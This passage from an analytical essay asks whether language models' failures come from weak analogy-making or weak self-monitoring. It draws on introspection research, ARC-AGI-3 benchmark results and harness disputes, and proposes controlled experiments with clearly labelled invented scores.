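The evidence for analogy-making is stronger, partly because Premise 3 requires only that models carry relations from one situation to another by some method. In word analogies, researchers have found the relations in the models' activations, linked their absence to failure, and repaired some of the failures by moving activations. The evidence for analogies between whole stories is weaker because it is mostly correlational. Most of the evidence on analogy-making also comes from fairly small open models, so it doesn't show how the best current systems make analogies.

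The strongest evidence for introspection concerns privileged access. Several research groups, working with different models, have found that models sometimes report an injection that no reader of the conversation could have known about, so it would be wrong to conclude that models have no access to their own states. But the reports are unreliable and often get the content wrong, and nobody has shown that they involve second-order computation, so a correct report does not prove strong introspection.

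None of these studies tests whether better introspection would improve reasoning. Lindsey's "bread" experiment comes closest because it concerns a mistake in the model's own output, but the model commented on the word only when asked about it in the next turn, and it had no task to solve. Some failures in word analogies have a partial explanation that doesn't involve self-reference. The relation was present at "Jane Austen" but did not reach the part of the network that needed it to complete the second pair.

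## Unfamiliar games: one gap and its explanations

Unlike the injection experiments, ARC-AGI-3 gives models problems to solve. It consists of 135 simple video games, which the player starts without being given the rules or the goal. When it launched in March 2026, the best language models scored 0.5% or less, and by November the best scored nearly 100%. Between those dates, people who had studied the failures gave two quite different explanations for them.

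### Intelligence as quick learning

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, makes the games. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. By this definition, a chess program that needs millions of practice games to become unbeatable is skilled but not very intelligent. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), similarly defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The definition doesn't include analogy or self-reference, so whether a system needs them to learn quickly is a question for experiments.

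The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely on things nearly everyone understands, such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

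ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch that humans score 100%. This means people can finish every game, not that the average person does. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished all its levels. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for a competition.

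### How the scoring works

For each level that a model completes, the score depends on how many actions it took:

level score = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *a* is the model's number of actions and *h* is the number taken by the median person among those who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as this person gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The foundation stops the run if the model goes over five times. A model that takes fewer actions than this person earns a small bonus, but the bonus can't make up for levels it doesn't finish. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

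Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose a model finishes the first two levels as efficiently as the median person and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20%. A model that finishes all five levels but always takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%. Their scores are close even though only the second model solved the whole game.

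The foundation originally compared models with the second-best human player. It changed this because one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

### First explanation: the models had the wrong theories

On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. The foundation's staff wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

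Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped or poured the paint. It never combined the two, and it scored zero.

The models also treated the games as ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Models then wasted moves testing rules that the real game didn't have.

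Sometimes a model won a level by luck and learned the wrong lesson from it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things. Opus changed its false theory to a new one, that clicking on each target would fill it, and never recovered.

These models did make comparisons, but most of those with Tetris and Frogger were what Gentner calls mere appearance matches, which share looks but not relations. The models were misusing analogy, or doing something that only resembles it. A person might also think of Breakout, but this wouldn't hurt her play if she dropped the idea once the game stopped behaving like Breakout. The lucky win isn't a case of missing analogy either, because Opus did carry a rule, though a false one, from one level to another that looked different.

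Missing self-monitoring explains the second level of that game better, because Opus kept its theory while its moves kept failing. It doesn't explain the first level, where the win seemed to confirm the theory and gave even a careful player little reason to doubt it. GPT-5.5 had nearly the opposite problem. In a game about mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect but didn't commit to it, and moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. It readily dropped theories, but may have lacked a record of why the mirror idea was a good one.

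According to ARC Prize, Opus compressed what it saw into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had difficulty compressing at all. This sounds like the account of intelligence that Aaronson favours, and it has the same weakness, because it redescribes the failures without saying what caused them. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is also indirect. The model didn't return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize studied separate runs in a mode meant to make it describe its thinking.

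### Second explanation: the software made the model forget

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software around the model that controls what information it receives and retains.

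Sol reasons in private text before it replies, and after each move the harness kept the reply but discarded the reasoning. On the next move, Sol had a record of its past actions and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold no more than about 42 pictures.

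OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning. It also replaced deletion with "compaction", which summarises the older part of a conversation when the conversation grows too long. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The right baseline for Sol's 38.3% is the 13.3%, because the official 7.8% comes from the semi-private games. Using 7.8% makes a nearly threefold gain look fivefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has a similar mismatch. It compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, the record at the time, which Opus 5 earned on the semi-private games. Scores on one set can't be safely converted into scores on the other, because the technical report describes the public games as easier than the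 semi-private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

OpenAI turned the two settings on one after the other and reports that each helped. But it published a score only for both together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from remembered reasoning and how much from a better summary of the moves.

Forgetting could also produce some of the failures that ARC Prize found. A model that no longer has its reasons for accepting an idea may well reconsider it, as GPT-5.5 did with the mirror. But OpenAI's comparison used Sol, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would have done if its reasoning had been kept. The comparison may not apply to Opus 4.7 at all. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface, without features that Claude's interface already offered.

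### Which settings are fair?

The foundation had a good reason to keep its harness plain, since a score obtained with a more elaborate one partly measures how well its builders anticipated the game. In early testing, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games with its weights unchanged. The researchers reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, which inflates the score. Still, the increase from 38.3% suggests that restoring Sol's memory was not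 enough. Schema requires the kind of checking that Opus 4.7 had neglected when it held on to a false theory, but it also gives the model a way to describe the games and lets it plan in code.

According to The Decoder, Chollet responded to OpenAI's result with a rule. It bars any harness built to solve the benchmark or given knowledge of the benchmark's format. It allows general settings if the company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to everyone who uses its interface. This excludes Schema and allows OpenAI's two settings. Chollet conceded that models from different companies would then play under somewhat different conditions, but he accepted this as long as the settings and costs were clearly reported.

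The human tests support his rule. The people whose actions set the baseline could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next, so a harness that deleted a model's reasoning did not give the model the same test.

### GPT-6 Astra and after

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both ways. In the "standard" harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" preserves its private reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. These are the scores on the semi-private games, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

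| Reasoning effort | Chosen notes only | Reasoning state preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. With effort held equal, the adapter raised the score by 36 to 81 percentage points.

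The last two rows are odd. With only its notes to rely on, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a model that can't reason privately does so in its visible reply, which is still available on the next move. The adapter also added more than 60 points with reasoning switched off, when there should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably came from something else the adapter does, such as how it handles long histories.

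With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This comparison is demanding because the median excludes people who didn't finish the level. ARC Prize found that a leading model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person does. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

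Astra did better than people by the foundation's measure of learning efficiency, but that measure counts only actions. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A measure that counted money or computing time would favour the people. ARC Prize does not consider Astra a general intelligence, because these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

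The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is half right. The harness accounts for the gap between Astra's two scores. But Sol had scored 7.8% under the official harness less than two months earlier, and Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes, so the model had also improved a lot.

Later models showed the same pattern. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, without naming the harness. The foundation released its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% under the standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% to 49.8%. Fable 5.2 had the highest score under the standard harness, 81.2%.

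Smaller models still mostly fail at the games. Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scores 2.82% on them, although it solves 89% of the foundation's original puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples and applying it to the next case.

### Memory or self-reference?

The adapter partly restores a record of the model's own thinking, including what it guessed, why it guessed it and what it meant to do next. The case for calling this self-reference is that a model that reads "I assumed that clicking teleports me, and it didn't" has a description of its own mistake and can act on it, much as Metacat used the record of its attempts to stop repeating them. The record resembles privileged access only superficially. An outsider who sees only the moves doesn't have it, but anyone the company allowed to read the stored text could learn the same things from it.

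The case for plain memory is that most of what a player needs to remember is about the game. ARC Prize quotes some of the notes Astra kept, in a shorthand it invented as it played. They record where objects are, how long the movable parts are, what each button does and which moves come next. Apart from the plans, none of this is about Astra. A person who forgot everything after each move would play terribly, and we would blame his memory without wondering whether he could represent himself. The large gain with reasoning switched off also supports this explanation. So does the winning entry in the foundation's 2026 research paper competition, in which Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, and let it search that history with code.

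Memory is the simpler explanation and probably accounts for most of the gain. But the adapter restores both kinds of record at once, so separating the two explanations would require a harness that restores only one.

Either answer contradicts a premise of the Hacker News argument, at least for Astra. If the preserved reasoning provides self-reference, then models already have it whenever developers leave that setting on, as OpenAI does in its own products, and premise 4 is false. If it provides only memory, then Astra's failures under the standard harness came mainly from forgetting, and premise 5 is false in this case.

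The argument could still be right about the earlier models. Both the model and the harness changed between GPT-5.5's 0.43% and Astra's 99.9%, but the score rose from 0.43% to 62.7% with the standard harness alone, so the models clearly improved. The scores don't show what changed in them. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's record to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Practice is another possible explanation. The technical report suggests that companies' models had trained heavily on puzzles like the foundation's earlier ones, because Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' numbering of colours without having been told it. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a company could still generate thousands of similar games for practice.

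Better self-monitoring is a third possible explanation. In a harness that let it write code, Astra built a set of tools for a maze game with moving guards, including a program that compared its predictions with what happened. A similar check could have helped Opus 4.7 when its theory about clicking failed, but it played without code, so we don't know whether it would have written one.

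## How to test which ability is missing

Memory, practice and self-monitoring could each explain why models improved so much at ARC-AGI-3, because all three may have changed at once. To find out which ability a model lacks, researchers have to vary how much a task requires each ability without changing how much it requires the others.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, the ability they want to measure, from performance, how someone does on a test. A person can have the competence and still perform badly, or perform well without it. Melanie Mitchell's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes a student who could solve a problem but freezes with nerves, and another who has memorised the textbook solution and fails as soon as the teacher changes the problem slightly.

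A test of one ability can hide that ability if it also requires others. Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth, and he concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later psychologists argued that younger babies do know. They may forget what they were looking for, or be unable to coordinate the movements that a search requires.

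Tests can place extra demands on language models in particular. Earlier models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) attributes to their receiving text as tokens rather than letters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer in the format a test requires but still assigns a higher probability to the right answer.

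*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) questions whether the distinction applies to language models. People struggle with sentences like "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", and the usual explanation is that they know the grammar but run out of working memory. The paper finds no reason to think more time or memory would change how a model handles such sentences. That may be true of a single pass through the network, but many models solve harder problems when they can reason before answering, so the distinction is still useful for them.

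Models can also succeed by using a rule the puzzle's designers didn't intend. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gave three reasoning models 480 grid puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. The puzzles were similar to the ARC puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019, but simpler. In one, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

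OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles when it was given the grids as text, and people, who saw only images, solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% of people's. When o3 was given images, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Accuracy alone overstated o3's ability to abstract with text and understated it with images. The comparison with people is less certain, because they might also have used shortcuts based on the numbers if they had seen the grids as text.

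### A clever horse and a bouncing puppet

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow methods from people who study babies and animals, because babies and animals can't explain how they think. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she recommends six principles. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test rival explanations with control experiments, vary the test items, investigate how a system gets its answers, separate competence from performance, and take failures and negative results seriously.

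Mitchell's example of a good control experiment is Oskar Pfungst's test of Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s who tapped out answers to sums with his hoof. Hans could do it without his trainer there, which seemed to rule out a trick. Pfungst, a psychologist, showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been using people's expressions to tell when to stop. Mitchell mentions a similar control in AI, where a system that answered questions about scientific diagrams could still answer them without the diagrams.

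Another of her examples shows how long it can take to find the right control. In a 2007 study, babies watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up in one scene and a square pushed it down in another. Nearly all the babies then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpers. In 2012 another team noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill but not at the bottom. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The original team's lead author replied with new experiments in 2015, but a replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

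In the original study, the helping and the bouncing always occurred together, so the babies' choices couldn't show which one mattered. Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection is likewise informative only if rival explanations predict different results, and they tried to build such a test with misleading "gaslight" prompts. Tasks that need self-monitoring are usually also longer and require more memory, so a test of self-monitoring has to compare tasks that are equal in length and memory demand.

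### Against a single scale of intelligence

A model's failure might also be weak evidence about its intelligence in general. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any way of combining performance across them into one score is arbitrary. Two equally plausible formulas might give the same system very different scores.

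Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. They argue that we shouldn't treat a bizarre mistake by an AI system as evidence that it lacks general intelligence, just as we don't treat optical illusions as evidence that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has broad abilities.

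*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) shows how a single score can mislead. It used 400 of the original ARC puzzles and tested five further uses of each puzzle's rule: writing it as a program, telling valid examples from invalid ones, inventing a new example, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. MiniMax M2.5 scored 73% on the ordinary puzzles and Kimi K2.5 scored 63%. But Kimi passed all five further tests on 39% of the puzzles, and MiniMax on only 21%.

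The scores are lower than the ordinary ones partly because passing several tests is less likely than passing one. A model with an 85% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. But that can't explain why the two models changed places.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, the blind spots of language models don't need a single explanation, and a system with little self-monitoring might still achieve a wide range of goals. But their warning is against drawing conclusions from isolated failures. If a model repeatedly failed tasks that need self-monitoring but succeeded on closely matched tasks that don't, that would be good evidence of a specific weakness, even without ranking the model on a scale of intelligence.

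### Crossing the two demands

Researchers could look for such a pattern with four versions of the same problem. Suppose a model first reads a solved example about a bakery where customers arrive faster than one till can serve them, then gets a new problem with the same structure and sums.

The researchers vary how much analogy the new problem requires by changing its setting. The easy version is about a busy butcher's shop, and the hard version is about aircraft waiting to land.

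To vary how much the model must monitor itself, they write the first few lines of its answer and include a mistake, such as treating two hours' arrivals as one hour's. In the easy version, the next sentence is "The hourly arrivals figure above is wrong." In the hard version, it is "The opening hours given above are correct", and the model has to notice the mistake by itself.

All four versions are about the same length, state the same facts and require the same correction. The researchers should also check beforehand that the model can do the sums. They could use mistakes the model actually made, but then they couldn't control what went wrong, and the model might not know enough to correct it.

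Here are some invented results:

| | Low demand for self-monitoring | High demand for self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand for analogy | 95% | 60% |
| High demand for analogy | 90% | 57% |

Raising the demand for analogy lowers the score by 5 percentage points when the demand for self-monitoring is low (95 − 90) and by 3 points when it is high (60 − 57). Raising the demand for self-monitoring lowers the score by 35 points when the demand for analogy is low (95 − 60) and by 33 points when it is high (90 − 57). The average drop is 34 points for self-monitoring and 4 for analogy. These results would suggest that the model has much more trouble noticing its own mistakes than applying a method from the bakery to the airport.

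The score in the bottom right corner shows whether the two demands make each other worse. If they cause failures independently, the chances of success multiply:

95% × (90/95) × (60/95) ≈ 57%

This matches the invented result, so combining the demands adds no difficulty. A score of 30% would have suggested that the two abilities compete for a resource such as memory, or that one depends on the other.

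The number of problems also affects how precisely the test can measure each loss. With 400 problems in each version, the margin of error would be about 5 points on the 35-point self-monitoring loss and nearly 4 points on the 5-point analogy loss. The self-monitoring loss would therefore be unmistakable, while the analogy loss would probably be real but could be tiny.

However, the losses also depend on how hard the researchers made each version. A more obscure analogy or a more obvious slip could reverse the result. Researchers should test each demand at several levels of difficulty and give the same problems to people. If people's scores also fell from 95% to about 60%, the slips would just be hard to spot, but if they fell only to 88%, the model would have a weakness that people don't share.

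### Repair tests

If a model fails because it lacks something, supplying it should help. In the hard-analogy versions, researchers could supply the mapping by telling the model that the aircraft correspond to the customers and the runway to the till. In the hard self-monitoring versions, they could supply a record of what the model read and assumed at each step, without identifying the wrong step. In a short problem, the record would mainly make the model's assumptions explicit, but in a long one it could also restore information the model had lost.

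To continue the invented example, suppose that on the version where the model scored 60%, the mapping raises the score to 61% and the record raises it to 88%. The record would then close 28 points of the 35-point gap, or 80%. The researchers should also test a useless text of the same length, because any interruption might make a model recheck its work.

The next step is to present the same record as another agent's notes. If the score again rises to 88%, the change of label makes no difference, which would suggest that the model lacked information, not self-reference. That result wouldn't explain why the model hadn't kept track of the information itself, which is part of self-monitoring. If the record helped only when labelled as the model's own, the model would be making some use of the fact that the work was its own. If the record helped more when labelled as another agent's, that would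 suggest that the model can find faults but doesn't check its own work for them.

Nobody ran this comparison on ARC-AGI-3, where the changed harness restored the model's plans together with its notes about the game.

The *PotARCin* experiment has a similar gap. Beger and colleagues found that models often contradicted rules they had stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program for a puzzle but failed another test of the same rule, the failed answer agreed with the program 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. The models also took each test in a new conversation, so they couldn't see the program they had written. A simple repair test would be to show them the program, first under their own name and then under another's.

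### The same mistake from the user and the model

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models without extended reasoning by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the mistake was to answer 3 when asked for 1 + 1. The model corrected this when it came from the user, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

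Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake)

For example, one model reached the right answer to school maths problems 36.3% of the time when the mistake was in its own reply and 55.6% when the user had made it. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy when the mistake was its own, was 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%.

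These models often had the information needed to correct the mistake, because they corrected it when it came from the user. This is the most direct evidence so far that poor self-monitoring can cause wrong answers. But a model responds to a user's mistake at the start of a new reply, which is a natural place for a correction, whereas a mistake in its own reply comes in the middle of an answer. Tsui acknowledges that his experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of whose mistake it is.

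The models also hadn't made these mistakes themselves. Tsui then collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as the user's mistakes, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may not have known how to correct many of the rest.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, although the word contains no information about the mistake or the model. The models could evidently correct themselves but usually didn't start to. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. One of them solved 91.6% of the school maths problems when the mistake was in its own reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message.

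Tsui's results therefore support premise 5 of the Hacker News argument when it is applied to models without extended reasoning, but give it little support for the strongest models of 2026, which normally reason before answering.

### Training one ability and testing the other

Researchers could also train a model to catch errors in problems that need no analogy, then retest it on all four versions. If the model had lacked self-monitoring, the 60% and 57% scores should rise, while the 95% and 90% scores should hardly change. A rise in the 90% score would suggest that the abilities have something in common, or that the training improved something general, such as effort. They should train a second group of models on the same number of problems without corrections, to show how much of the gain comes from practice alone.

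Tsui tried part of this. He trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 solutions written by reasoning models, which often correct themselves partway through. More than 98% of the solutions came from subjects other than maths, yet the training shrank the blind spot by 76% on tests made up mostly of maths problems. The habit of self-correction therefore seems to carry over between subjects. Tsui did not test whether the model also got better at analogies.

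Knowledge of what influenced an answer carries over less well. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to say whether an answer depended on information in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion. To determine whether it did, they removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model now gave that answer at most once, and as not influential if it gave it three or four times.

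Training on four kinds of information raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at judging the influence of user suggestions from 49%, about chance, to 86%. The improvement partly carried over to new kinds of information. But training on user suggestions alone made models worse at judging the influence of other kinds, such as retrieved passages, which should not have happened if they had learned to observe their own decisions. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect, and they measured the models' reports but did not test whether better reports led to better reasoning.

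Two other studies train models to judge their own answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 after training. Training may not account for the whole increase, because the untrained models stated their confidence in words, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence with a probe. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained some models to rate their confidence in one answer and others to compare their confidence in two, then tested each group on the other task and on new subjects. Adding an analogy test to such a study would show whether the training affects only self-monitoring.

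### Comparing many models

Researchers can also compare many models instead of changing one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains factor analysis, a method that treats models like people taking an exam and benchmarks like the questions. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another, a shared ability, or "factor", may explain both results. If analogy and self-monitoring are separate abilities, tests of analogy should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of self-monitoring.

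In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten common benchmarks. Separate abilities could still produce this result, because larger and newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren in the same way, because both increase with age. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against separate abilities, and against Chilson and Schwitzgebel, whose case is stronger if different abilities correlate weakly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models, in which researchers found three factors. The main one had a correlation of 0.70 with a measure of model size.

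The choice of tests also affects the result. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied the method to 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation and three explained 77%, so the method can separate models' abilities when the tests differ enough.

Even if two abilities were perfectly correlated across models, they could still be separable within one model. People with long arms usually have long legs, but someone with a broken leg can still use their arms. Repair and training tests are better evidence on this point because they change one ability at a time.

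Comparing models can also show whether each model's self-assessments are specific to it. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that when only one of two models reports confidence on a question, it is nearly always the one that reports confidence more often in general. Most of the disagreement therefore reflects the models' overall confidence, and little of it seems to come from knowledge of their particular strengths.

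In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues tested both abilities in the same models, among 16 mental operations, and found notable weaknesses in self-monitoring. But they judged analogies by whether the answers and reasoning were right, and parts of self-monitoring by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Without matched problems, a lower score for self-monitoring doesn't show that it is the weaker ability.

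### Fair comparisons with people

Human baselines can mislead if people and models are tested under different conditions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, people in experiments may get instructions, practice rounds and attention checks, while models get the problem without preparation. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) also cites research on the importance of matching conditions. In the bakery experiment, people and models should get the same text and the same practice. If the model can write out its reasoning, people should have pencil and paper.

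The inserted slip is harder to reproduce with people, because a person would probably notice that someone else had written part of her answer. Researchers might have to use slips that people really made. They should also give people the repair tests. If people also do much better with a record of their work, a model's need for one isn't evidence that it lacks something people have.

*Agentic Large Language Models* warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet either. It is also risky to assume that an ability essential to people must be essential to machines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists abilities that seem important for general intelligence, but says that some aspects of human thinking are probably irrelevant to AI.

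### What each hypothesis predicts

The table lists five possible conclusions with invented scores. The scores are in this order: low demand for both analogy and self-monitoring, high demand for analogy only, high demand for self-monitoring only, and high demand for both.

| Hypothesis | Example scores | What should help | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring is missing | 95, 90, 60, 57 | A record of the model's work, or a prompt to check it | A useless text of the same length helps just as much |
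| Analogy-making is missing | 95, 60, 90, 57 | The mapping | The model states the right mapping unaided and still fails |
| Both are missing | 95, 60, 60, 38 | The mapping for one gap and the record for the other | One repair closes both gaps |
| Neither is missing | 95, 93, 92, 90 | More memory, effort or practice on the tasks the model fails | One demand causes a large loss, even with everything else matched |
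| They can't be separated | 95, 70, 70, 30 | Either repair, for both gaps | A repair or training improves one and leaves the other unchanged |

If neither ability is missing, the scores should be close together, though not necessarily high. Scores of 60, 58, 57 and 55 would fit, and would mean that something common to all four versions, such as the sums, was causing most of the errors.

The last hypothesis is the hardest to test, because researchers who fail to separate the abilities may have used poor problems. It may also be that "analogy" and "self-monitoring", which are categories from human psychology, don't correspond to separate abilities in a language model.

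No published study appears to have combined the crossed problems with both repairs and the change of label. Even if one did and found the pattern in the first row, the Hacker News argument would need two more results. The first is that models with a larger self-monitoring gap fail more often at ordinary work, such as the research tasks that Epoch AI set, than models of similar general ability with a smaller gap. The second is that closing the gap makes those failures less common. If a model learned to catch its slips but still failed at the same work as often as before, premise 5 would be false for those failures.

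Defenders of the argument should say in advance which kind of self-reference they mean, because if they chose the meaning after seeing the results, they could explain away any of them. The crossed problems test self-monitoring, and the change of label tests whether a model treats a record differently when the record is its own, but neither tests introspection in the strong sense.
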